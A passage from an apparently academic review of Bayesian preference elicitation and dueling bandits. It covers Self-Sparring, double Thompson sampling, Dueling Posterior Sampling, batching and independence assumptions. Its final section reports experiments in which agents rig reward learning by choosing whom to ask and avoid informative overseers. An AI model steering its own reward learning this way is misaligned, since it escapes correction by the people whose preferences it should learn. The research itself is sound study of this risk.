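4. adds $\eta$ to the winner's $S$ and to the loser's $F$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, normally 1.

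The beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1. It is flat for an option with no record and narrows around the option's win rate as results come in. The three styles therefore start with an equal chance of selection. If the learner shows A and B, and A wins, the chance of having the highest score in the next draw becomes 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C. C's distribution hasn't changed, but its chance has fallen from 0.33 because A now tends to draw higher scores.

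These scores estimate how often an option beats the opponents it meets, not its reward, and those opponents change over time. If (2, 1, 0) is the true function, B beats C 73% of the time but beats A only 27% of the time, so B scores well while it mostly meets C. As the learner comes to pick A for both sides of the comparison, B mostly meets A and its score falls towards 0.27. A's score settles at 0.5 because A is mostly compared with itself. The update counts a self-comparison as one win and one loss, which would lower the average score of a style with one win and no losses from 0.67 to 0.6, even though the user revealed nothing. Sui and colleagues prove that the learner still converges on the best option, under a condition on how preferences vary with quality.

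The learning rate $\eta$ also departs from Bayes' rule. In their simulations with two options per round, the researchers set it to 3.5 after tuning it on separate data. Each answer counted as three and a half answers, so the learner became confident much faster than the evidence justified.

Self-Sparring extends easily to more than two options per round. The learner makes $m$ draws and shows $m$ options, and the user can rank them all or just name a favourite. For very large sets of options, keeping separate counts is impractical because the learner would have to try every option at least once. A Gaussian process prior therefore replaces the beta distributions, so that if a two-page report wins, the estimate for a three-page report also rises. Each draw is a whole curve over the options, and the learner picks the option at its highest point. The researchers acknowledge that they assume people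 can compare any set of options equally well, when in practice very different options can be hard to compare. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) adds another kind of feedback to Self-Sparring by letting the wearer suggest a better gait as well as choose between two.

### Double Thompson sampling

Wu and Liu keep a record for each pair of options instead of each option. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, the learner's belief about the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $\text{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,W_{ji}+1)$. This belief doesn't require a reward function, so preferences may form cycles. The learner looks for the *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the most others. If an option beats every other, it is also a *Condorcet winner*.

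The algorithm also uses confidence bounds to filter out unpromising choices. With $n_{ij}$ comparisons of the pair so far, the upper and lower bounds in round $t$ are

$$u_{ij},\,l_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}}{n_{ij}}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls the width (0.51 in their experiments). Each round has five steps:

1. For each option, count how many others it could still plausibly beat, meaning that $u_{ij}$ is above 0.5. Keep only the options with the highest count.
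2. Draw a win probability for every pair. From the options kept in step 1, choose the one that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw new win probabilities for every option against the one just chosen. The chosen option's probability against itself is fixed at 0.5.
4. Leave out any option whose lower bound against the chosen one is above 0.5, and take the highest of the remaining draws as the second option.
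5. Show the pair and record the winner.

The learner compares an option with itself when no eligible rival has a sampled probability above 0.5 of beating it. It therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop exploring.

The filter in step 1 guards against options that look strong because they beat weak opponents by a wide margin. Wu and Liu imagine a winner that beats every other option with probability 0.501, and a runner-up that loses narrowly to the winner but beats everything else every time. In most draws, the runner-up wins more comparisons than the true winner, so without the filter the learner would keep choosing it first. With the filter, the learner drops the runner-up once it is sure that the runner-up loses to the winner, but this can take a long time. Even if the winner beat the runner-up with probability 0.55, with $\alpha=0.51$ it would take roughly 1,500 comparisons of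 the two for the upper bound on the runner-up's chance of winning to fall below 0.5.

The filter in step 4 matters when no option beats every other. Without it, if the Copeland winner loses to one rival, that rival would repeatedly get the highest sampled probability in step 3, and the learner would keep comparing the two long after the answer was clear. In Wu and Liu's simulations of such a case, the unfiltered algorithm never settled on the winner, and its regret grew in proportion to time. They also report that the step 1 filter rarely came into play in most practical settings, and that the unfiltered version may do better in some of them.

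In a small problem, the filters can take effect early but only briefly. If A beats B in each of the first three rounds, B's upper bound against A falls to 0.49, so the learner can't choose B first in round four. If round four doesn't involve B, the bound rises above 0.5 again in round five, because $\ln t$ has grown while B's record against A is unchanged.

Neither pattern of preferences is possible under the Bradley–Terry model, where an option that beats the runner-up must do even better against the options that the runner-up beats. A learner that draws whole reward functions can therefore use a simpler rule. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes double Thompson sampling as drawing twice, independently, from a posterior over rewards and comparing the best option under each draw. If each draw is a reward function, this rule is the same as Wu and Liu's, apart from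 the filters. Wu and Liu's second option is the strongest opponent of the first, and under a reward function the option with the highest reward is the strongest opponent of every other option. Karlekar and colleagues still drop candidates whose upper bound on reward is below the best lower bound, to compensate for errors in their approximate posterior.

### The running example, question by question

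Before any answers, the functions (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), which favour A, B and C, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the learner wants every question to be informative. It draws a first option and then draws a second, repeating the second draw until the two options differ. If $p_i$ is the probability that option $i$ is best, the learner asks about $i$ and $j$ with probability

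$$p_i\,\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}+p_j\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_j}$$

The two terms cover the two orders in which the pair can be drawn. The learner asks about A and B with probability $0.5\times0.3/0.5+0.3\times0.5/0.7\approx0.51$, about A and C with probability 0.33, and about B and C with probability 0.16.

Suppose the user prefers A when asked about A and B, as in the previous section. Multiplying each function's prior probability by the probability of this answer under that function (0.731, 0.119 and 0.731) gives 0.366, 0.036 and 0.146. Dividing these by their total, 0.548, gives posterior probabilities of 0.67, 0.07 and 0.27.

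C is now more likely to be the best style, although the learner did not ask about it, because each hypothesis is a complete reward function that ties the value of C to the values of A and B. The function that favours C also ranks A above B, so the user's answer supports it. If the user had preferred B, C's probability would have fallen to 0.12. Before asking the question, the learner should expect C's probability to stay at 0.2 on average, because the possible rise and fall balance out.

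At the same time, C's *average* reward has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6, because C was a reasonable second choice under the function that favours B, and that function has lost most of its weight. C is now more likely to be the best style, but also more likely to be the worst. A learner that ranked styles by average reward would now have less reason to ask about C. Posterior sampling instead makes C the main rival to A, as shown in the table, which assumes that the user prefers A in the second question too.

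| Stage | A, B, C is best | Ask A–B | Ask A–C | Ask B–C | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| After "A over B" | 0.67, 0.07, 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| After "A over C" as well | 0.87, 0.03, 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

After one answer, the learner almost never asks for a comparison of B with C, and nearly four in five questions compare A with C. This helps because comparing A with B can't distinguish the two leading functions. After two answers, virtually every question compares A with another option, and C comes up about four times as often as B because it is about four times as likely to be best.

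A later answer can reverse the narrowing. If the user had preferred C to A in the second question, the probabilities of A, B and C would have become 0.25, 0.15 and 0.61. B's probability would have recovered a little because C also scores higher than A under the function that favours B.

Because this rule doesn't maximize information, it can favor a less informative question. After the first answer, asking about A and C would provide an average of 0.28 bits of information about which function is true. Asking about B and C would provide 0.23 bits, and A and B only 0.07, but the learner asks about A and B four times as often as about B and C. This makes sense if the user has to read both reports, because B and C are both probably worse than A. If reading takes no effort and only the number of questions matters, asking about A and B so often wastes questions.

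### When both draws pick the same option

Without redrawing, the two draws in the example would agree 38% of the time before any answers and 77% of the time after two. Showing the best style twice (or just delivering it) is sensible if the goal is low cumulative regret, but it wastes a question if only simple regret matters.

The same problem arises with ordinary rewards, where Thompson sampling eventually measures little except the option it currently rates best. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proposes *top-two Thompson sampling* as a remedy. The learner draws a sample from the posterior, finds the best option in that sample, and tosses a coin, which may be biased. On heads it measures that option. On tails it keeps drawing samples until a different option is best, and measures that one instead. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza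 Mitigation Strategies* (2017) applied this rule to public-health decisions. A learner that asks for comparisons can choose its two options by the same redrawing, but it doesn't need the coin because a comparison includes both.

The way the learner redraws affects how often it asks about each pair. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) repeat only the second draw, as in the example above. If the learner instead discarded both draws and started again, it would ask about the three pairs with probabilities of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19. It would ask about A somewhat less often, because repeating only the second draw always keeps the first.

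Redrawing also takes longer as the learner becomes more certain. If A has a probability of 0.87 and is drawn first, the learner needs about eight more draws on average to find a rival. At 0.999, it needs a thousand. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore limit the number of tries, after which the learner picks a rival uniformly at random. With a limit of 30 and a probability of 0.99 for A, the learner would reach the limit about three-quarters of the time when A is drawn first. It would then pick most of A's rivals at random, with weak options as likely as strong ones. With many options this could waste a lot of questions, so the limit should be high.

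Another way to avoid a repeat is to exclude the first option and take the best of the others under a single new draw. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) does this. In the example, if A comes first, the learner picks B with probability 0.8 and C with 0.2, whereas redrawing gives 0.6 and 0.4. B becomes more likely because it ranks second under the most probable reward function. If the options also included style D from the previous section, which is worth 1.5 under every function, D would be paired with A most often even though it can't be the best. Redrawing would never select D, because it only selects options that are best under at least one plausible reward function.

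A learner can also limit exploration to one of the two options being compared. One method in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) first takes the option with the highest estimated reward, then samples each option's advantage over it to choose a challenger. The paper also proposes symmetric versions that draw both options together from one posterior.

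### Dueling Posterior Sampling

For tasks with several steps, Novoseller and colleagues combined Self-Sparring's two draws with an existing method that uses posterior sampling to explore an unknown environment. The learner in their Dueling Posterior Sampling has one posterior over the environment's transition probabilities (the *dynamics*) and another over rewards. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of transition probabilities $\tilde p_1$ and a reward function $\tilde r_1$. Independently, draw $\tilde p_2$ and $\tilde r_2$.
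2. Use value iteration to find the best policy for each pair, which gives $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$.
3. Follow each policy for one episode in the real environment, to get trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$.
4. Ask the person which trajectory they prefer.
5. Update the posterior over dynamics with the transitions in both trajectories.
6. Update the posterior over rewards with the preference.

For an episode of $h$ steps, value iteration sets $V_{h+1}(s)=0$, because no reward remains after the last step. It then works backwards with

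$$V_j(s)=\max_a\Bigl[\tilde r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{j+1}(s')\Bigr]$$

and records the action that achieves the maximum in each state at each step. The learner follows the resulting policy for the whole episode. In effect, it commits to one guess about the world for long enough to see where that guess leads.

For the dynamics, the learner uses a *Dirichlet distribution* for each state and action, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. To update it, the learner adds the number of times each next state has occurred to the prior's parameters (Truong, *Model-Free Preference Optimization*). The reward update is the regression on differences in visit counts from the previous section.

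Suppose the assistant can write a summary now, worth 1 to the user, or ask a colleague for data first. If the data arrive, it can write a report with tables, worth 2, but if they don't, the report is late and worth nothing. Assume the learner knows these rewards but not how reliable the colleague is. With a flat prior, two successful requests and one failure give a $\text{Beta}(3,2)$ posterior for the probability that the data arrive. Asking for data is the best policy when the drawn probability is above 0.5, which happens in 69% of draws. The two draws therefore produce different policies 43% of the time, even though the learner knows the rewards.

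In the other 57% of rounds, both draws produce the same policy, but the round may still be useful. The colleague might send the data in one episode and not in the other, so the user would compare two different reports. For this reason, Novoseller and colleagues include no redraw step. The preference is wasted only if the two trajectories visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, because the difference in counts is then zero. This will happen often in a nearly deterministic environment, so adding redraws there would be reasonable.

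The learner gets far more information about dynamics than about rewards. In two episodes of $h$ steps, it observes $2h$ transitions, but the user gives only one answer about both episodes. Novoseller and colleagues therefore expect it to learn the dynamics much faster than the rewards. It can also learn about dynamics from episodes that nobody judges.

Choosing each question requires solving two planning problems. This takes less computation than the samplers for learning from demonstrations, which had to solve a planning problem for every proposed reward function because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the best policy under that function. Computing the likelihood of a comparison requires no planning, since it depends only on the total rewards of the two trajectories.

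Running the policies is often the most demanding part. The algorithm is designed for problems where trying something in the real world takes as much effort as asking about it, as when a robot works with a person. With a good simulator, the learner could generate many trajectories and show the person only the most useful pair.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* uses almost the same loop for a different purpose. Its learner uses a set of stored comparisons to sharpen its priors over the dynamics and rewards before asking any questions. After the last question, it recommends the best policy for the most probable combination of dynamics and rewards. Averaging over the posterior would be safer, as we saw with style D.

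### Sending questions in batches

So far the learner has updated its posterior after every answer, which is often impractical when many people answer at once or when answers come back overnight. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) defines the batched version of the problem, in which the learner commits to a fixed set of comparisons and receives all the answers together. Dwaracherla and colleagues, for example, sent 32 questions at a time.

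Posterior sampling can choose a batch of questions without modification, because the learner can make as many draws as it likes from the same posterior. In the running example, a first batch of 32 would contain on average about 16 questions on A and B, 10 on A and C, and 5 on B and C. A rule that always picks the most informative question would select the same one 32 times, unless it had an extra mechanism to vary the questions.

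But the learner can't react to answers within a batch. The table above suggests that this matters most at the beginning, since the first answer raised the probability of asking about A and C from 0.33 to 0.78, while the second raised it only to 0.80. So it makes sense to start with small batches and enlarge them later. Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021), in *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, found that letting the algorithm choose the length of each batch as it ran worked much better than fixing the lengths in advance.

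They studied ordinary numerical rewards, as did *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). Both papers prove that Thompson sampling can keep the same long-run growth in regret even if the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) have a similar result for comparisons in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, but for algorithms they designed specifically for batches.

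The evidence for double Thompson sampling itself comes from simulations. Wu and Liu delayed the answers in runs of a million rounds and compared their algorithm with ECW-RMED, which decides how often to compare each pair from the win rates observed so far. ECW-RMED's regret rose much faster than double Thompson sampling's as the delay grew. On one data set with several equally good options, ECW-RMED had lower regret when delays were short, but not once answers arrived in batches of more than about 300.

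## Which independence assumptions does the method need?

A learner that receives a batch of 32 answers updates its posterior by multiplying their 32 likelihoods. This is correct only if the answers are independent in a particular sense. Papers in this field use "independence" for at least six different assumptions. Some keep the posterior correct, while others only save computation or make a proof possible. Below, $H_t$ is the history up to round $t$ (every question, action, answer and outcome), and "$X$ is independent of $Y$ given $Z$" means that once $Z$ is known, $Y$ gives no further information about $X$.

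### Two separate draws

Sui and colleagues and Novoseller and colleagues both choose the two sides of a comparison with independent draws from one posterior. For reward functions, this means

$$P(r^{(1)},r^{(2)}\mid H_t)=P(r^{(1)}\mid H_t)\,P(r^{(2)}\mid H_t)$$

The draws are independent only given the history. Over a whole run they are closely related, because both come from a posterior based on the same answers. The formula requires only that the second draw use fresh random numbers.

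Reusing the first draw in a simple bandit would mean comparing an option with itself, which gives the learner no information. Reuse does less harm in a task with several steps, where one policy can produce two different trajectories.

Bayes' rule gives the right posterior for any pair of options, however the learner picked them, so it doesn't need the draws to be independent. The draws only affect how useful the questions are. In the running example, before the user has answered any questions, the shown pair includes the user's best style with probability 0.38 if the learner reuses its draw, 0.60 if it makes two independent draws, and 0.72 if it redraws until the two options differ. Redrawing makes the second option depend on the first, so the rule that does best here violates independence. Independent draws are mainly useful in proofs, where they let the analyst treat one side of the comparison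 as an ordinary bandit learner facing an opponent whose choices gradually stabilize.

### Preferences and the environment

The learner in Dueling Posterior Sampling keeps one posterior for rewards and another for the environment's dynamics. Write $\phi$ for whatever the learner doesn't know about the environment, such as how often a colleague sends data on time. Separate posteriors are legitimate under three conditions:

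- before any data, $r$ and $\phi$ are independent, so $P(r,\phi)=P(r)\,P(\phi)$;
- given $r$ and the question, an answer doesn't depend on $\phi$ or on the earlier history;
- given $\phi$ and the action (with the state in which the learner takes it), an outcome doesn't depend on $r$ or on the earlier history.

Let $x_t$ be what the learner does in round $t$ and $z_t$ what it then observes. Let $Q$ be the rounds in which it asks the person something, and $E$ the rounds in which it acts in the environment. The learner chooses $x_t$ by some rule $\pi(x_t\mid H_{t-1})$. The probability of the whole history is then

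$$P(H_T\mid r,\phi)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(x_t\mid H_{t-1})\;\prod_{t\in E}P(z_t\mid x_t,\phi)\;\prod_{t\in Q}P(z_t\mid x_t,r)$$

To get the posterior, multiply by $P(r)P(\phi)$ and divide by the same expression integrated over all $r$ and $\phi$. The first product contains neither $r$ nor $\phi$, so it comes out of the integral and cancels. What remains splits into a part that involves only $r$ and a part that involves only $\phi$:

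$$P(r,\phi\mid H_T)=\frac{P(r)\prod_{t\in Q}P(z_t\mid x_t,r)}{\int P(r')\prod_{t\in Q}P(z_t\mid x_t,r')\,dr'}\;\times\;\frac{P(\phi)\prod_{t\in E}P(z_t\mid x_t,\phi)}{\int P(\phi')\prod_{t\in E}P(z_t\mid x_t,\phi')\,d\phi'}$$

With a thousand candidate reward functions and a thousand candidate environments, the learner stores two thousand probabilities instead of a million. The result also covers questions about trajectories, because the environment affects which trajectories the person sees, but given those trajectories, the answer depends only on $r$.

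The cancellation is also why the learner may choose questions adaptively. Its rule can use earlier answers, the current posterior and random numbers, because each is either in the history or unrelated to $r$ and $\phi$. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) factors the probability of a history in the same way, and its posterior over environments contains no policy terms.

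Simple averages can be biased when earlier answers determine whether the learner asks again. Suppose the user is indifferent between A and B, and the learner asks a second time only if A loses the first time. A's observed win rate is 1 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.625 even though the true rate is 0.5. The posterior needs no correction, because the decision to ask again depended only on an answer that the posterior already includes.

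The cancellation fails if whoever selects the questions knows something about $r$ that isn't in the record. For example, an office manager might know the user's favourite style and strike out every question that mentions it. If the question "A or B?" remains, C must be the favourite, but a learner that updates only on the answer "A" would give C a probability of 0.27. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes data collection as an adaptive design problem in which the learner chooses annotators as well as comparisons. Choosing annotators based only on the record is harmless for the same reason as choosing questions that way. But the cancellation fails if annotators pick the questions they feel strongly about, because their choice is itself evidence about $r$.

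Even when a learner keeps separate posteriors for outcomes and preferences, how useful it is to ask about preferences depends on what the learner believes about outcomes. In the test problem from *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), option $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. The user values these outcomes at $\theta_a$ and $1-\theta_a$, and only a query gives information about $\theta_a$. The option's expected reward is $\phi_a\theta_a+(1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a)$. When $\phi_a=0.5$, this is 0.5 whatever the user prefers, so an answer about that option doesn't help a learner that considers both outcomes equally likely.

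### Are preferences and circumstances really unrelated?

In *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025) describe a learner that recommends restaurants. Each restaurant has separate scores for price, taste and service, and each user has a weight for each of these. Scores and weights both vary from round to round, but Cao, Shi and Shroff explicitly assume that they are independent within a round. They call this common in real applications, since a user's preferences don't influence a restaurant's location or prices.

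This is an assumption about random variation between rounds, whereas the factorisation above needs one about the learner's prior. The same argument could support either assumption, but in both cases it only rules out correlation caused by the user influencing the restaurant, not correlation from common causes. Suppose the user is in a hurry on half of all evenings and cares about speed only then, and these are the evenings when the restaurant is crowded and slow. The average weight on speed and the average speed score are both 0.5, so multiplying them predicts an average satisfaction of 0.25 from speed, when the true average is zero.

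Wrongly assuming that $r$ and $\phi$ are independent in the prior mostly makes the learner ignore useful evidence. Suppose half of all users like tables, but 80% of users with a reliable colleague do, because they are used to having data. A learner that finds the colleague reliable should then raise its probability that the user likes tables from 0.5 to 0.8. With separate posteriors, that probability stays at 0.5 until the learner asks the user about tables. A few direct questions would make up for the ignored evidence.

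Cao and colleagues also point out that when users reveal their weights after every recommendation, regardless of what was recommended, the learner doesn't need to explore preferences. A learner that asks for comparisons does need to, because what it learns depends on which comparisons it asks for.

### When answers mix goals with beliefs

The condition that answers depend only on $r$ is harder to defend. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that when people compare unfinished trajectories, they think about what will happen next, so their choices reflect their beliefs as well as their goals. In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure, and each step lowers its reward by 1. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps by another route. Two people with the same goal can choose different clips. One who thinks the left edge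 is a dead end prefers B, despite the extra step, while one who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right prefers A.

The same can happen with reports. The assistant can write a summary, worth 1 to the user, or ask a colleague for data and write a report with tables. If the data arrive, the report is worth either 2 or 0.5 to this user, with equal prior probability. If they don't, it is worth nothing. The user compares a finished summary with a clip that ends just after the request goes out. The learner is given the colleague's delivery rate, 90%, and its model assumes that the user knows it too. The model therefore predicts that the user will choose the summary 31% of the time if the report with tables is worth 2, and 63% of the time if it is worth 0.5.

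But suppose this user values tables at 2 and thinks that the colleague delivers only 20% of the time. Such a user chooses the summary 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as the learner predicts for someone who doesn't care for tables. Asking more questions of this kind raises the probability the learner assigns to the wrong reward function.

Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a trajectory by its *bootstrapped return*, which adds the person's own estimate $V$ of what the last state is worth:

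$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, and $V$ captures the person's beliefs. The researchers prove that $r$ correctly ranks long-run outcomes even if those beliefs are false. The theorem requires that the person's preferences fit some reward function, and that the person compares clips by imagining one consistent process that continues from each. How often each state occurs in the long run of that imagined process must not depend on where a clip ends.

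The test used a grid of 25 squares and two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people's answers. However, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any one person will answer. Learning was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because $V$ then cancels. This suggests that the assistant should show finished reports instead of half-finished work.

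The method also depends on how people judge clips. If they ignore the future, the learner can fit $V=0$ without loss. But Marklund and Van Roy find that their model can also go wrong if people judge each action by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action, and have false beliefs about the environment. This exception may matter because the 2022 study of short clips mentioned earlier found that people's answers follow regret more closely than total reward.

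Once beliefs enter the answers, the posterior may no longer factor. Write $b$ for the person's beliefs. Then

$$P(r,b,\phi\mid H_T)\;\propto\;P(r)\,P(\phi)\,P(b\mid\phi)\prod_{t\in E}P(z_t\mid x_t,\phi)\prod_{t\in Q}P(z_t\mid x_t,r,b)$$

If the person's beliefs $b$ are independent of the facts about the environment, $\phi$, then $P(b\mid\phi)=P(b)$ and the posterior still factors into one term for $\phi$ and another for everything else. If the person knows something about the environment, each answer is also evidence about $\phi$, which can be useful. For example, a user who never waits for the colleague may have good reason not to.

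### One answer at a time

The learner multiplies likelihoods because it assumes that each answer depends only on the reward function and the question:

$$P(y_t\mid r,q_t,H_{t-1})=P(y_t\mid r,q_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the question and $y_t$ the answer. Without knowledge of $r$, answers are not independent, and if they were, no answer would help to predict another. In the running example, the learner initially expects the user to prefer A to B with probability 0.55. After hearing "A over B" once, it expects the same answer again with probability 0.69. The assumption is that $r$ accounts for all of this connection.

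The posterior is correct only if this assumption holds or the model explicitly accounts for the dependence. Suppose a software fault records one "A over B" answer twice. The function that favours B has a probability of 0.065 if the learner counts the answer once, and 0.011 if it counts the answer twice. The duplicate cuts the probability to about a sixth without adding any information. With ten copies, the probability would be about six in a billion, and posterior sampling would in effect never draw that function again.

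The effect is similar if the user remembers their earlier answer. If they are equally likely to repeat it from memory or to judge afresh, the function that favours B should have a probability of 0.043. The second answer then adds some information, but much less than the formula implies.

Rankings can cause double counting that is easier to miss. Sui and colleagues let a user judge several options at once and then update on every pairwise result. Suppose the user ranks the styles A, B, C. Treating the ranking as three independent pairwise answers gives the function that favours A a probability of 0.95. If the user made the ranking by picking the best of three and then the better of the remaining two, each with Bradley–Terry noise, the correct probability is 0.90. For the function that favours B, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.07 respectively.

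In their regret proof for Dueling Posterior Sampling, Novoseller and colleagues require the error in each answer to average zero whatever the earlier comparisons and errors were. This condition is weaker than full independence. It allows a user to become more or less erratic over time, but repeating remembered answers violates it, because an earlier mistake makes the same mistake more likely.

When many people answer, each person's answers are usually dependent on one another, and *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, says it is more realistic to treat them that way. In its data on students comparing European universities, students who spoke good Italian leaned towards Milan by about one standard deviation of the noise in a single answer. If a learner fits one reward function to all the students, an Italian speaker's answers about Milan will tend to deviate from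 it in the same direction.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows roughly how much correlated errors reduce the effective sample size. If each person answers $m$ questions and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ answers are about as informative as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones for estimating an average. Two hundred answers from ten people, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to about 42 independent answers. The review's remedies include giving each person their own random deviation from the shared reward function, so that answers are independent given that person's rewards. This restores the assumption by adding the individual differences missing from $r$, but makes the model harder to fit.

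*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is. It alternates between estimating the true preference for each comparison and calculating how often each annotator reported a different one. This gives careless annotators less influence. The method can't detect a mistake that most annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, because its estimate of the true preference would contain the same mistake.

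Shared errors appear to be common. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two data sets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. One would expect far fewer reversals if their inconsistency were only independent noise around the same views.

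### Behaviour and the policy behind it

A learner that watches a person act needs a different assumption. In the model of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, the reward function influences the person's policy and the policy produces the behaviour $D$, with no other route from rewards to behaviour:

$$P(D\mid \pi,r)=P(D\mid\pi)$$

The formula for the posterior over rewards relies on this assumption, because it averages $P(D\mid\pi)$ over the policies that a person with rewards $r$ might follow. The assumption is nearly true by definition if "policy" covers everything that determines what the person does. But the lemma also requires the policy to be *reactive*, meaning that each action depends only on the current state.

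Habits violate the assumption that choices are independent. Suppose the user once chose style A as a template and has accepted it ten times since. The softmax rule with $\eta=1$ treats these as ten new decisions and gives the function that favours A a probability of 0.99998. If only the original choice involved any thought, the probability should be 0.81. The learner can reduce the problem by including the previous action in the state, so that the policy can represent repeating that action.

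Remarks also carry information about $r$ that doesn't come through the policy. A user who picks A while saying "I'd rather have C, but there's no time" reveals a preference for C that the choice alone doesn't show. The posterior computed from actions is still valid given those actions, but it leaves out the remark, which is the most useful evidence. A learner that only asks for comparisons doesn't need this assumption. One that combines demonstrations with comparisons needs the two to be independent given $r$, which fails if people answer questions to justify their earlier actions.

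### Separate priors for each option

Many bandit algorithms start with independent beliefs about each option:

$$P(r)=\prod_i P(r(i))$$

Independent priors are optional because Bayes' rule works with any prior. In the running example, the styles' rewards are not independent under the prior, so the answer "A over B" also lowered C's average reward. With independent priors that gave each style the same range of possible rewards, C's average would not have changed.

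Independent priors make each update easy to compute but require many more questions. Sui and colleagues note that regret must then grow in proportion to the number of options. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, every option has its own flat prior for outcomes and another for preferences, so a learner who gets an answer about one option learns nothing about the others. Their upper bound on the information a learner can gather in $T$ rounds is $|\mathcal A|\ln(4T)$, which is proportional to the number of options $|\mathcal A|$.

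Correlated priors can save most of this effort. Suppose the rewards of a two-page report and a three-page report are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$. Learning one reward exactly multiplies the variance of the other by $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.9$, this removes 81% of the variance in the second report's reward before anyone has read that report. The Gaussian process version of Self-Sparring relies on such correlations, and Sui and colleagues conjecture that its regret depends on the complexity of the similarity pattern rather than the number of options. However, if the assumed similarities are wrong, errors spread from one option to another.

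Rewards that are independent in the prior also become correlated after the first comparison. In the Gaussian regression model from earlier, with $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$, the rewards of A and B start out uncorrelated. One comparison between them raises the correlation to 0.5, because the answer reduces uncertainty about their difference but not about their average. An algorithm that keeps a separate distribution for each option, as the basic version of Self-Sparring does, discards this correlation after every answer, which is a further approximation even if the independent prior was correct.

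The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the random part of each option's appeal is independent of the others'. This assumption about noise is separate from the assumption of independent priors. Suppose a user sees styles A and B and a copy of A in a different font, and likes all three equally. The model predicts that the user will pick each a third of the time, but someone who regards the two versions of A as the same thing will pick B about half the time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons of two options can't reveal correlations in the noise, but that asking for the best of three can. Each pair provides only one probability, which a small gap in average appeal or a large amount of noise could explain equally well. A learner may be able to ignore these correlations if it only ever asks about pairs, but it needs to account for them if it will let users pick from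 a menu.

### Asking without changing the answer

Everything so far assumes that $r$ is there to be found and that questions leave it alone. In symbols, the person's reward function after the questions is the same $r$ as before, whichever questions the learner asks. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when this fails and the learner is also trying to maximise the reward it ends up with. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the probability of a reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ has the form

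$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over possible environments. The environment, which here includes the person, determines the right reward function, and the history only helps to identify the environment. A weaker property, *unriggable*, requires only that no policy can change the reward function that the learner expects to end up with.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is the easier way to earn reward. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each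 parent says "banker" with probability one half and the child can't shift the average result. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version of this problem, with the mother's answer as the correct one. An agent that could rig the process walked to the mother just to hear "banker", an answer it could already predict. It scored 9.5, while going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This scored 4.9 under its unresolved half-and-half mixture of reward functions, but $-0.1$ under the correct one. In the unriggable case, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. This appeared to score 5.2 on average, but actually scored 2.45.

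Bayesian elicitation with a fixed $r$ is uninfluenceable by construction. No question can change the probabilities that the learner expects to end up with, just as asking about A and B left C's expected probability unchanged. This result depends on the model's assumption that questions don't change $r$. If questions do change people's preferences, the learner will treat the change as information about preferences those people already had.

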